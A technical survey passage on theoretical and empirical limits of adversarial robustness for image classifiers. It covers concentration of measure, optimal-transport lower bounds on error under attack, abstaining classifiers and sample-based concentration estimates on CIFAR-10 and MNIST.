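The error-region theorems show that most inputs are close to a misclassified one, but the perturbation between the two may also change the correct label. This matters in a concentrated space, because the true boundary between classes may be closer to an input than the nearest misclassified point is.

### When the correct answer changes too

If inputs follow the standard Gaussian distribution in any dimension, and two true classes A and B each have probability one half, the isoperimetric inequality implies that at least 99% of all inputs lie within a distance of 2.33 of class A. The remaining inputs, at most 1% of the total, all belong to B, so at least 98% of B lies within 2.33 of A. For a classifier with 1% error, the inequality guarantees an error within the same distance for only half of all inputs. An attacker who moves an input in B that far may well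 have changed its correct label to A.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) states that if we divide a sphere, ball or cube into a few parts of non-negligible size, most points lie near a point of another part. The true classes are one such division, so a small change can move most inputs into another class. The moved input still counts as an error under the error-region definition, but it need not resemble the familiar adversarial image, which a person would label the same as the original.

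Dohmatob's class-conditional theorem relies on concentration within each class. The attacker moves only through inputs that the class itself can produce, so if the classes are disjoint, the correct label never changes. For example, suppose two classes each fill a unit sphere in 500 dimensions, with the centres 10 apart. If a classifier errs on 1% of one sphere, half of that sphere's points are within about 0.10 of an error on the same sphere and 99% are within 0.21, while every point of the other class is at least 8 away.

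In this example, a flat boundary halfway between the spheres makes no errors, and no change shorter than 4 can cross it. The class-conditional theorem doesn't rule out this classifier because it applies only to classifiers that make some errors without an attacker. Dohmatob (2020) notes in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* that many earlier limits have the same condition. When classes are well separated, these limits constrain imperfect classifiers but don't rule out a robust one.

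### All possible images

In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) accept that small changes can alter the correct answer, including when people classify the images. They weight all possible digital images equally and call a class "interesting" if it is non-empty and contains at most half of them. For images of s by s pixels and any c > 0, they prove that the fraction of an interesting class's images that stay in the class under every change of up to cs + 2 pixels is less than 2·exp(−2c²). With s = 224, changing at most 367 of the 50,176 pixels can move more than 99% of the class's images to another class.

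The proof uses a graph that links any two images that differ in one pixel. Suppose at least a 2·exp(−2c²) share of the images in a class could withstand up to cs + 2 pixel changes. Every image within cs + 2 changes of these robust images would then also belong to the class. But by Harper's theorem on such graphs, the images within that distance number more than ½·exp(2c²) times the robust ones. The class would then contain more images than it has, which is a contradiction.

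For colour images with s = 224, fewer than half of the images in any interesting class of any classifier withstand 325 changed colour values. No universal bound can be much stronger, because some classifiers come fairly close to it. One example checks whether the sum of all colour values reaches half its maximum, and at least half of the images in its darker class withstand 46 changed values.

To apply the theorem to human judgement, Dai and Gifford imagine a person who labels images on a screen and uses a record of past answers to stay consistent. The person and the record together form a classifier. If the person leaves at least half of all possible images unlabelled because they look like static, the labelled images form an interesting class. For more than 99% of them, changing at most 367 pixels can produce an image that the person would not label. Dai and Gifford connect this with line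 drawings, which convey meaning with few pixels, and show a drawn parachute that remains recognisable over a photograph or static. They conclude that a vision system aligned with human vision should not resist every small perturbation.

We can infer little about photographs from this, because they are a vanishing share of all possible images. Most images that a person would label are probably close to static, with something barely visible in them, so it is unsurprising that a small change can erase it. The interpretation also depends on measuring a change by the number of pixels it alters. In Euclidean distance, the corresponding bound for 8-bit colour images is about 6.3, or 4% of the typical distance between images, but adding a line drawing to an image can change it by much more than that.

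### Very dense classes

A theorem about photographs has to allow for classes that fill very little of the space of possible images. The cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues accounts for this with U, the highest density of the class relative to the uniform density. But U can be enormous even for a class that looks widely spread.

Take a class spread evenly over a sub-cube with sides of 0.81 in 3,072 dimensions. Its density is U = 0.81⁻³⁰⁷² ≈ 10²⁸¹. For a classifier that gives the class half of the cube, the theorem bounds the safe share at Euclidean distance 10 by

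U·exp(−100π)/(20π) ≈ 10²⁸¹ · 10⁻¹³⁸ = 10¹⁴³.

Since no probability exceeds 1, this says nothing. The bound stops being informative once the sides are shorter than about 0.90.

The class can still be vulnerable when the bound is uninformative. Shrinking the whole cube onto the sub-cube moves a typical point by at most about 6.1. Within the sub-cube, any set containing 1% of the class is within 0.9 of more than half of the points, so it is within about 7.1 of more than half of the whole cube. If the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to the class, some points within that distance of the set must get a different label. Fewer than 1% of the class's members are therefore safe at distance 10.

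Classes with shorter sides can escape if they are also far apart. For example, two classes could occupy sub-cubes with sides of 0.6 in opposite corners of the cube. A classifier can separate them by checking whether the average coordinate is below one half. The distance from a member of either class to the decision boundary is typically 11.1, with a standard deviation of only 0.17, so almost no attack of size 10 succeeds. The sub-cubes overlap, but only a fraction (1/3)³⁰⁷² of each class lies in the overlap.

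### Clusters, thin supports and heavy tails

Clustered data can escape the bounds because errors in one cluster may be far from all the other clusters. Suppose the data form 100 equally likely clusters with wide gaps between them, and a classifier mislabels every point in one cluster and no others. Its standard risk is 1%, and its adversarial risk stays at 1% until the perturbation budget is comparable to the gaps. The class-conditional theorem also gives no useful limit when a single class consists of several such clusters.

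If a class occupies fewer dimensions than the cube, it has no volume and U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues propose adding a little random noise to every pixel and applying the theorem to the thickened class. This works only if the class occupies nearly all dimensions. For a flat support parallel to the cube's axes and noise of up to 0.01 in either direction, each missing dimension multiplies U by 50. At distance 10, the bound is informative only if no more than about 80 of the 3,072 dimensions are missing.

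A thin support can still be concentrated within itself. For a class that fills a unit sphere in d dimensions, the upper bound on the distance to the nearest error depends on d, not on the number of pixels in the inputs. With 1% error, half of the class is within about 0.74 of an error when d = 10, and within about 0.10 when d = 500.

With heavy tails, errors can be both rare and extremely far from most inputs. For example, suppose each input is a standard Gaussian vector multiplied by a random scale that exceeds t with probability 1/t, for t ≥ 1, and the errors are the 1% of inputs with the largest norms. When the dimension n is high, the errors have norms above about 100√n, while half of all inputs have norms below about 2√n. Two inputs are typically 3.9√n apart, and allowing perturbations of up to this size raises the risk only from 1% to 1.04%. Dohmatob (2020) therefore treats light-tailed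 classes separately from classes about which we know only moments, such as a finite covariance matrix.

### Enlarged MNIST

Shafahi and colleagues isolate the effect of dimension by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with an m-by-m block of identical pixels, which multiplies the dimension by m². They prove that the best robustness any classifier can reach on the original digits, against perturbations of Euclidean norm up to b, equals the best on the enlarged digits against perturbations of norm up to mb.

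The proof turns each kind of classifier into the other.

1. Given any classifier for large images, we can classify a small image by enlarging it first. A change of length b to the small image becomes a change of length mb to the large one, because each squared pixel change now appears m² times. Any attack that fools the combined classifier at budget b therefore fools the large-image classifier at budget mb. So the best large-image classifier is no more robust at mb than the best small-image classifier is at b.
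2. Given any classifier for small images, we can classify a large image by averaging each block first. The square of an average of m² changes is at most 1/m² times the sum of their squares, so a change of length mb shrinks to length b or less. The combined classifier is therefore at least as robust at mb as the small-image classifier is at b.

The typical distance between enlarged digits also grows by the factor m, so the limit remains the same fraction of that distance in every dimension. If U stayed fixed, this fraction would halve under the cube theorem each time the number of pixels quadrupled. But U is infinite here, because repeated pixels add dimensions without adding variation. High dimension alone therefore does not make a task vulnerable.

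Networks with ordinary training, however, were much easier to fool on enlarged digits. After adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, the size of the perturbation needed to fool the networks doubled when the images grew from 28 to 56 pixels per side, and doubled again from 56 to 112, as the theorem predicts for the best classifiers. The extra fragility of the ordinary networks therefore came from how they were trained.

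Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56-by-56 images of digits, which have 3,136 dimensions, with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072. Both tasks have ten classes, but the CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the greater variety within the photographic classes. This explanation is plausible, but attacks on particular networks cannot establish the limit for all classifiers.

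### Robustness requires small volume

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, instead ask what a robust classifier implies about the data. Suppose inputs lie in the unit ball in n dimensions and a classifier has adversarial risk at most δ at Euclidean budget b, under the original-label definition. Then at least one class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in a set whose volume is at most exp(−nb) times that of the region the classifier assigns to that class. If the K classes are equally frequent, every class has at least 1 − Kδ of its probability in a set whose volume is at most exp(−nb) times that of the largest region assigned to any class.

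To prove this, take a class for which the classifier withstands the attack with probability at least 1 − δ. Let A be the region where it gives this class's label, and let S be the set of points whose surrounding ball of radius b lies entirely in A. All members of the class that withstand the attack are in S. Writing B for the unit ball, the Brunn–Minkowski inequality gives

vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ vol(S)^(1/n) + b·vol(B)^(1/n).

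Since A lies inside B, it follows that vol(S) ≤ (1 − b)ⁿ·vol(A) ≤ exp(−nb)·vol(A).

This is a weak condition, even though exp(−nb) is tiny in high dimensions. The proof assumes that no attack can take an input out of the unit ball, so all data must already lie in a ball of radius 1 − b, which has only (1 − b)ⁿ of the unit ball's volume. The theorem improves on this only by a factor equal to the share of the unit ball that the classifier assigns to the class.

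The condition is also far from sufficient, as Pal and colleagues recognise. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a ball of radius 0.9 in 3,072 dimensions, and the sign of the first coordinate determines the class. Both classes satisfy the volume condition for b = 0.1. But the first coordinate has a standard deviation of only 0.016, so an attacker can move almost every input and its mirror image in the other class to the same midpoint, where no classifier can do better than guessing.

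Their converse theorem also requires the classes to be separated. Suppose each class has a core set that holds at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most γ of its probability lies within 2b of the other classes' core sets. Then some classifier has an adversarial risk of at most δ + γ at budget b. It assigns each class's label to all points within b of that class's core set, except those also within b of another core set. If an input lies in its own class's core set and more than 2b from the others, every point within b of it gets the right label. The proof does not use volume. *Concave Certificates* (2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition, but only for a particular classifier on a finite set of data points.

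A task from Pal and colleagues escapes the bounds. One class lies within 0.1 radians of a pole of the unit sphere, with every angle in this range equally likely, and the other covers the rest of the sphere evenly. The first class has infinite density at the pole, so the sphere theorem gives no limit on robustness. Pal and colleagues put the classifier's boundary at 0.1, where a move of 0.05 takes half of the first class across it. With the boundary at 0.5 instead, the classifier makes no errors on the first class under any move shorter than 0.4 and, in 100 dimensions, errs on fewer than one in a billion members of the second.

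In another example from Pal and colleagues, small volume provides only limited protection. Coordinates range from −1 to 1, one class fills a very thin slab around x₁ = 0, and the other fills one around x₂ = 0. They construct a classifier whose adversarial risk is at most about 2b when the attacker's perturbation budget is b, or 10% at b = 0.05. But at a budget of about 1, an attacker can move every input to where the slabs cross, and no classifier does better than guessing. Two inputs in 3,072 dimensions are typically 45 apart, so perturbations that are sublinear in the typical distance still succeed.

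Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of real image classes by enclosing at least 30,000 altered copies of each class's images in a box. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average box had the volume of a sub-cube with sides of 0.45. At 96 by 96 pixels, the sides were about 0.05. These figures are rough because the copies came from only 300 originals per class, but they are far below 0.90, the side length at which the cube theorem stops being informative for distance 10. They did not attempt to measure whether the classes are also separated, which is much harder.

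### Two meanings of "concentration"

Pal and colleagues originally called a distribution "concentrated" if it places high probability on a set of small volume. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) renamed this property localization to distinguish it from concentration of measure. A single suitable set is enough to establish localization, whereas concentration of measure is a condition on every set with half the probability and does not involve volume.

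A uniform distribution on a sub-cube with sides of length a illustrates the difference. The distribution becomes more localized as a shrinks, but its concentration function in Hamming distance is at most 2·exp(−t²/n) at distance t, whatever the value of a. In Euclidean distance, if a classifier errs on 1% of the class, half of the class is within 0.93a of an error, so shrinking a even brings errors closer.

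A class can therefore be both localized and concentrated, like each of the two distant spheres. When classes are localized, a decision boundary can lie far from all of them, but concentration still limits the robustness of any classifier that makes errors within a class.

Pal and colleagues observe that people sometimes mistake a badly written 5 for a 6, yet are rarely fooled by small changes to digits. If digits were strongly concentrated, most of them would lie close to one that people misread. One explanation is that the ambiguous digits lie far from typical ones, as in the example of the mislabelled cluster.

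The 2024 paper also extends the volume condition to attackers who change k coordinates by any amount, replacing exp(−nb) with exp(−k²/n) times a constant of at least 1. Because people can still recognise natural images after a few pixels change, Pal and colleagues infer that these images are localized. But for k = 10 and n = 3,072, exp(−k²/n) is 0.97, so resistance to ten changed values implies almost nothing about the data.

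### Classifiers that abstain

Shafahi and colleagues consider a classifier that can answer "don't know". If it labels only a very small part of the cube and abstains everywhere else, an attacker may be unable to reach a wrong label. But they point out that the attacker can still push images into the region where the classifier abstains.

The same geometry applies to abstentions as to errors. If a classifier abstains on 1% of standard Gaussian inputs, an attacker with a budget of 2.33 can force it to abstain on at least half of them. Forcing an abstention is even easier if the classifier labels too small a region. Suppose a class fills a sub-cube with sides of 0.81 in the middle of the 3,072-dimensional cube, and the classifier abstains everywhere else. For half of the inputs in the class, changing one coordinate by less than 0.0001 is enough to force an abstention.

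Abstaining halves the separation that classes need against an attacker with budget b, from 2b to b. If a classifier labels only the core sets and abstains elsewhere, the attacker cannot turn one label into another as long as the core sets are more than b apart. But the attacker can force an abstention on any input within b of a point outside its core set. A mail filter that passes doubtful messages to a person can tolerate some forced abstentions, but an attacker who makes most messages doubtful still defeats it.

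## What is the lowest error any classifier can reach against an attacker?

Concentration of measure limits only classifiers that already make some errors. To find out whether an accurate classifier can withstand an attacker, we can compare the classes. If an attacker can make members of two classes look the same, every classifier must fail on some of them. Optimal transport measures how often this can happen, and for two classes it gives the lowest possible error exactly.

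### Indistinguishable pairs

Let x belong to one class and y to another, and suppose some point z lies within the attacker's budget b of both. The attacker can turn either input into z. A classifier gives z only one label, so under attack it errs on x or on y. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) calls such a pair adversarially indistinguishable. In Euclidean space, and in any other space with midpoints, a pair is indistinguishable exactly when d(x, y) ≤ 2b.

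Errors here follow the original-label definition, since under the error-region definition a perfect classifier would make the lowest error zero.

Suppose the two classes are equally frequent and have distributions P₁ and P₂. Set the cost of moving x to y to 0 if the pair is indistinguishable and to 1 otherwise, and let C be the optimal transport cost between P₁ and P₂. The theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues is

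lowest error = (1 − C)/2.

Half of the proof is a counting argument that bounds the error from below. For a pair (x, y) drawn from any coupling of P₁ and P₂, a classifier can withstand attacks on both inputs only if cost(x, y) = 1, so it gets at most 1 + cost(x, y) of the two right. Its accuracies on the two classes therefore add up to at most 1 plus the average cost. The error is one minus half this sum, so it is at least (1 − average cost)/2. This bound holds for every coupling, and the coupling with the lowest average cost gives the highest bound.

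### A matching with three points per class

Suppose class A consists of the points 0, 4 and 10 on a line and class B of the points 2, 5 and 7, all equally likely, with b = 1. Without an attacker, a classifier can label all six correctly. The indistinguishable pairs have one point from each class, at most 2 apart: (0, 2), (4, 2) and (4, 5).

A transport plan pairs each point of A with a point of B. If we pair 4 with 2, no other indistinguishable pair is left, so the average cost is 2/3 and the bound is only 1/6. Pairing 0 with 2 and 4 with 5 gives a better bound. Only the pair of 10 and 7 then has cost 1, so the average cost is 1/3 and every classifier has an error of at least 1/3.

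One classifier that attains this assigns A to inputs from −1 to 1 and from 9 to 11, and B to all others. It labels 0, 5, 7 and 10 correctly under every attack. It mislabels 4, and the attacker can make it mislabel 2 by moving that input to 1. That makes two errors on six inputs, so the plan and the classifier are both optimal.

With n points in each class, the lowest error is M/(2n), where M is the number of indistinguishable pairs in the largest possible matching. By the König–Egerváry theorem, M is also the smallest number of points we must delete to leave no indistinguishable pair. The best classifier accepts errors on these deleted points. If the classes are not equally frequent, the lowest error is the largest total probability we can match in indistinguishable pairs, leaving the rest unmatched. This is a partial transport problem, and *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*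 (Kim and Kwon, 2026) studies its statistics.

### From transport plans to classifiers

For general distributions, Kantorovich duality takes the place of the König–Egerváry theorem. It states that C is the largest possible value of

(average of g over P₂) − (average of f over P₁)

among functions with g(y) − f(x) ≤ cost(x, y) for every pair. A classifier supplies two such functions. Let f(x) be 0 if it withstands every attack on x and 1 otherwise, and let g(y) be 1 if it withstands every attack on y and 0 otherwise. Then g(y) − f(x) equals 1 only if the classifier is safe on both inputs, and such a pair costs 1. The difference of averages is the sum of the two accuracies minus 1, which is 1 − 2·error.

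We still have to show that the best f and g come from a classifier, since they might take values strictly between 0 and 1. Bhagoji and colleagues do this by following chains of pairs through an optimal transport plan, but a random threshold gives a shorter argument. Costs never exceed 1, so we can choose optimal f and g with values between 0 and 1. We draw t uniformly between 0 and 1, then round each function to 1 where it is at least t and to 0 elsewhere. If a pair costs 0, then g(y) ≤ f(x), and rounding preserves this. Averaging the rounded functions over t gives back the originals, so for some t the rounded functions do at least as well as the originals. The classifier gives the first label to every point that the attacker can reach from an input where the rounded f is 0, and the second label everywhere else.

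Functions with only the values 0 and 1 describe sets, so we can also write the cost as

C = max over sets U of P₁(U) − P₂(U_2b),

where U_2b is the expansion of U by 2b. Dohmatob derives this in 2020 from a theorem of Strassen and credits Pydi and Jog with an independent proof for distance-based attacks. In the example, U is {0, 10}, which holds 2/3 of class A, and its expansion by 2 holds 1/3 of class B. Expansion therefore limits robustness here too, but the set that expands consists of correctly classified inputs from one class, and we measure its growth by how much of the other class it covers.

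The optimal plan also gives an attack, in which the attacker moves the two members of each indistinguishable pair to a common point, for instance 0 and 2 to 1, and 4 and 5 to 4.5. This attack forces an error of 1/3 on every classifier, so the attacker can choose it before seeing the classifier. Dohmatob concludes that ordinary training on suitably attacked data could replace adversarial training, though finding the optimal attack requires knowing both class distributions.

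### Two Gaussian classes

Suppose the classes follow Gaussian distributions with identity covariance and means m and −m, and the attacker has a Euclidean budget b ≤ ‖m‖. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that the lowest error is Q(‖m‖ − b), where Q(t) = 1 − Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. For ‖m‖ = 3 this gives:

| Euclidean budget b | Lowest error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13% |
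| 1 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 15.9% |
| 3 | 50% |

To force this error, the attacker shifts every input by b straight toward the mean of the other class. The two shifted Gaussians have means of length ‖m‖ − b, and no classifier can separate them with an error below Q(‖m‖ − b). The classifier that checks the sign of m·x reaches exactly this error, because an attack of length b changes m·x/‖m‖ by at most b. In 3,072 dimensions, the shift that makes the classes identical is less than 4% of the typical distance between inputs. Dohmatob connects such fixed shifts with universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on many images.

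Against a Euclidean attacker, the same classifier is best at every budget. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift every coordinate by b, which is enough to remove the signal from any coordinate whose mean is b or less. If all coordinates of m are non-negative, the best classifier gives coordinate i the weight wᵢ = max(mᵢ − b, 0), and the lowest error is Q(‖w‖₂).

For example, let one feature have mean 2 and 500 weak features have mean 0.1, so that ‖m‖ is again 3:

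| ℓ∞ budget b | Lowest error of any classifier | Weights proportional to m | Strong feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13% | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| 0.05 | 1.2% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 2.9% | 10.3% | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | 3.6% | 68% | 3.6% |

The weak features greatly reduce the error when there is no attacker, but they do not help once b reaches 0.1. A classifier therefore has to give up some ordinary accuracy to be as robust as possible. Bhagoji and colleagues attribute this tradeoff to a mismatch between the distance that limits the attacker and the shape of the data distribution.

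They also consider a learner who has to estimate m from examples. Suppose m has 3,072 coordinates, drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1/55. With 10 training examples, the lowest expected error of any learning method is about 0.2% without an attacker, but 12% when an attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. With 100 examples, the error under attack falls to about 0.003%. These figures account for the remaining uncertainty about m, which the printed formula omits, though including it changes them little. Robustness can thus require more data even when a highly robust classifier exists.

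### Where concentration gives a different answer

For these Gaussian classes, optimal transport and isoperimetry give the same lower bound on error. If a classifier errs on 0.13% of each class, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality also gives a minimum error of Q(3 − b) under a Euclidean attack.

The two approaches differ when the classes do not overlap. The transport theorem bounds the error of the best possible classifier, and this bound is positive as soon as the attacker can bring some members of the two classes together, even if a classifier makes no errors without an attacker. In the earlier example of two unit spheres with centres 10 apart, no pair is indistinguishable for budgets below 4, so C is 1 and the lowest error is zero. Concentration describes how fragile an imperfect classifier must be, even when a perfectly robust one exists.

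### The "3 versus 7" experiments of 2019

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the lowest possible error for classes 3 and 7 in three image datasets: the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. They took 2,000 training images from each class, linked every pair at most 2b apart and found the largest matching.

The adversarially trained networks used for comparison were 99.9% accurate on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 97% accurate on CIFAR-10 when there was no attacker. Under Euclidean attacks, their error was above the lower bound, and the gap grew with the attack budget, especially on CIFAR-10. A stronger attack could only have widened this gap. Training stopped converging beyond a budget of 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10.

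The gap does not prove that a much better classifier for new images exists, because the best classifier for these 4,000 images can draw its boundary around each of them individually, which may not help with any other image. In an extreme case, both classes follow the same standard Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions, so every classifier has an error of 50% even without an attacker. But among 2,000 samples from each class, the closest pair from different classes is typically about 73 apart, so the matching gives a lowest error of zero until the attacker's budget reaches about 37. Dohmatob notes that the number of samples needed to estimate the transport cost generally grows exponentially with the dimension.

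A positive result from a sample is much more reliable. The best classifier for a sample does at least as well on that sample as the best classifier for the whole distribution, so the lowest error on the sample is, on average, no higher than the true lowest error. Replacing one image changes the size of the largest matching by at most one pair. By McDiarmid's inequality, the lowest error computed from 4,000 independent images therefore has less than a 0.1% chance of exceeding its average by 3 percentage points or more.

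For ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the lower bound on error was almost always zero for budgets below 0.5, the budget at which any two images can both be turned uniform grey. On CIFAR-10 the bound became positive only beyond 0.2, while the defences of the time worked up to about 0.1. Bhagoji and colleagues conclude that the classes are well separated in ℓ∞ distance, but the results show this only for the samples, and the underlying classes may be closer together.

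### Bounds from limited knowledge of the classes

If we know little about the two distributions, we can still bound the error with a plan that is not optimal for the 0-or-1 cost. Take the plan that attains the Wasserstein distance W_p, whose cost is the p-th power of the distance moved. By Markov's inequality, it moves an input further than 2b with probability at most (W_p/2b)^p, so

lowest error ≥ ½·(1 − (W_p/2b)^p).

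Dohmatob and, independently, Pydi and Jog obtained bounds of this type. Dohmatob's is valid but weaker because it counts only pairs within b of each other, rather than 2b.

Another of Dohmatob's bounds uses only how far the inputs lie from the centre of their class. If the centres are D apart and at most a share α(t) of each class lies further than t from its centre, the same counting argument with 2b gives a lowest error of at least ½ − α(b − D/2).

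Both bounds show when classification becomes hopeless, but they are weak at small budgets. For the Gaussian classes with means ±m, W_p equals 2‖m‖ for every p, so the Wasserstein bound is positive only beyond b = ‖m‖, where the exact error is already 50%. The tail bound is worse in high dimensions, because inputs lie far from their own centre. With ‖m‖ = 3 in 3,072 dimensions, it gives no useful bound until the Euclidean budget is about 58. The tail bound does better in ℓ∞ distance, where it reaches 49% at a budget only 5.2 larger than the one that makes the two classes identical.

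### More than two classes

With three or more classes, the attacker can move members of several classes to the same point, where the classifier can label only one of those classes correctly. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim gave a transport formulation of this problem in 2023. If a fixed attack moves class i to the distribution νᵢ, weighted by the class's frequency, the classifier does best by choosing the class with the largest νᵢ at each point. Its probability of being right is then the sum of the largest νᵢ over all points. The attacker minimizes this probability, and the lowest error is one minus the minimum.

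*An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) turns the problem of finding this lowest error into a linear program for finite datasets. The method lists every group of inputs from different classes that the attacker can bring to a common point, including groups of one. The program then divides the probability of each input among the groups that contain it and minimises the total weight of the groups.

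With three classes, a classifier that answers at random can have a lower error than any classifier with fixed answers. For example, suppose three equally likely classes each consist of one corner of an equilateral triangle with sides of 1.9, and the attacker's Euclidean budget is 1. The attacker can move inputs from any two corners to the same point, but not from all three, because the centre is 1.10 from each corner. The optimal solution gives each pair a weight of 1/6, for a total of 1/2, so the lowest error is 1/2. A classifier with fixed answers can withstand attacks on only one corner, so its error is at least 2/3. A classifier can reach 1/2 by choosing at random between the two possible classes wherever two corners are within reach, provided the attacker cannot predict the choice. With two classes, randomness does not help, because the threshold argument always yields a classifier with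 fixed answers.

With K classes of n inputs each, the number of groups can grow like n^K. García Trillos and colleagues therefore allow only groups of up to L inputs. This can only raise the total weight, so the result is still a lower bound on the error. Each group of k > L inputs in the full solution raises the total by at most k/L − 1 times its weight. They also adapt Sinkhorn's algorithm, which adds an entropy term to the problem and corrects the weights for one class at a time. This method is much faster at large budgets but gives a slightly lower bound.

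In tests on all ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 100 images per class, allowing groups of three instead of only pairs made almost no difference as long as the lowest error was below 30%. With four classes of 50 images, the full problem could also be solved, and in that range pairs alone gave the same answer in almost every case. At larger attack budgets, the number of groups grew so quickly that the linear program was stopped early.

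### Cross-entropy instead of error rate

Most networks learn by minimising cross-entropy, the average of −ln v, where v is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the transport formulation to this and other losses. For each input, a classifier guarantees some minimum probability for the correct label under every attack. If an attacker can move a group of inputs with different labels to a common point, their guaranteed probabilities add up to at most 1. Within this limit, maximising the average guaranteed probability gives the lowest error rate, and maximising the average of the logarithms gives the lowest cross-entropy.

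For the six points on the line, the lowest possible cross-entropy under attack is 0.46. A classifier reaches it by guaranteeing the correct label a probability of ½ at 0, 2, 4 and 5 and a probability of 1 at 7 and 10. The earlier classifier with fixed answers has the lowest possible error rate, but its cross-entropy is infinite because under attack it gives the correct label of 2 and 4 a probability of zero. The lowest error rate, 1/3, is also a lower bound on cross-entropy because −ln v is at least 1 − v, but the bound is loose.

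García Trillos and García Trillos found the same ordering on 50 images each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. The bounds rose in steps under ℓ∞ distance because many pairs of images are almost equally far apart. Their solver did not converge within its limit for cross-entropy at large ℓ∞ budgets.

### How the estimate depends on the sample

Kim and Kwon show that the lowest error under a fixed budget can jump when the data barely change. In their example, three equally likely classes each consist of a single point, at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the attacker has an ℓ1 budget of 1. The attacker can move all three points to the origin, so the lowest error is 2/3. If the third point starts even slightly farther out, the attacker can no longer make it coincide with either of the others, and the lowest error drops to 1/3. The jump occurs because the origin is exactly at the limit of the budget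 from each original point, and a slightly larger budget brings the lowest error back to 2/3.

Replacing the fixed budget with a cost that grows smoothly, such as (distance/b)^p with p > 1, avoids such jumps. If the associated dual problem has a unique solution, which has been proved for a broad class of two-class problems, the lowest risk computed from N samples varies around its own mean like a normal variable, with a standard deviation proportional to 1/√N. This result does not bound the distance between that mean and the true value. Adding random noise to the data gives a version of the result centred on the true value for the noisy data, rather than for the original data.

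The best classifier for a sample of N points may do worse on the whole distribution. In n ≥ 3 dimensions, its expected excess risk is at most a constant times N^(−1/n), so halving this bound takes 2ⁿ times as many samples. If the data is bounded and has a lower intrinsic dimension, a number k slightly larger than that dimension can replace n in the leading term. Even with k = 20, halving that term takes about a million times as many samples.

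## Are real images concentrated enough for the bounds to matter?

Concentration limits the robustness of every imperfect classifier, but only if the inputs are concentrated, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs. We do have samples from it, and these are enough for a rough estimate of the smallest adversarial risk that an error region of probability at least α can have:

h(α, b) = the smallest possible μ(E_b) among sets E with μ(E) ≥ α.

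One minus this number is the intrinsic robustness, the best robust accuracy open to any classifier whose standard risk is at least α.

### Estimating concentration from samples

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, gave the first general method.

1. Choose a family of simple sets, such as all unions of T balls.
2. Using half of the images, search the family for a set that contains at least a share α of them and whose expansion contains as few as possible.
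3. Count how many of the other images fall in this set and in its expansion.

The family has to be limited because an unrestricted search would overfit. It could pick a set containing 5% of the images in the first half and nothing else. Hardly any other image lies within a small budget of these, so the set would seem hardly to grow, but it would contain almost none of the images in the second half. The expansions have to be simple too, because the search also counts the images in them, and simple sets can have complicated expansions. When Mahloujifar and colleagues tried sets defined by a neural network, the results on the two halves differed widely.

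Apart from sampling error, the estimated adversarial risk can only be too high, because the family may leave out the slowest-growing set and the search may miss the best set in the family. A low estimate therefore shows that concentration does not force much vulnerability, but a high estimate is inconclusive because a better set may exist. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value as the family and the sample grow together, provided the search finds the best set each time, which their actual search does not guarantee.

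### From 18.1% to 6.3% on CIFAR-10

For ℓ∞ attacks, they placed boxes around dense groups of similar images and used everything outside the boxes as the error region. On CIFAR-10, with a standard risk of at least 5% and a budget of 8/255, the best region contained 5.9% of the held-out images, and its expansion contained 18.1%. The expansion contained 13.7% of the images used for the search, so there was some overfitting even with 40 boxes.

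For comparison, a network that Madry and colleagues trained adversarially in 2018 had an error rate of 12.7%, which rose to 53.0% under attack. A region with 14.2% of the images grew to only 29.2%. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the figures under attack were much closer, at 10.7% for the network and 8.3% for the region. Mahloujifar and colleagues took this as a sign that the MNIST network was already near the limit.

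Prescott and colleagues replaced the boxes with half-spaces. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift a weighted sum of pixels further when the absolute weights have a larger sum, so a half-space grows slowly only if that sum is small and the images still vary a lot along the weights. The search starts from the principal components, the directions in which the images vary most. It raises the entries of each component to various powers, with higher powers concentrating the weight on fewer pixels, and keeps the best result.

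| Data | ℓ∞ budget | Required standard risk | Adversarial risk, boxes | Adversarial risk, half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5% | 28.8% | 7.3% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 5% | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.01 | 5% | 10.2% | 5.6% |

The CIFAR-10 half-space contained 5.2% of the held-out images before expansion and 6.3% after, so concentration guarantees an attacker a gain of at most about one percentage point at this error rate. With roughly 30,000 held-out images, the sampling error is about 0.14 points. The MNIST result overturns the earlier suggestion that the 2018 network was near the limit, which had looked close because boxes were a poor choice of set.

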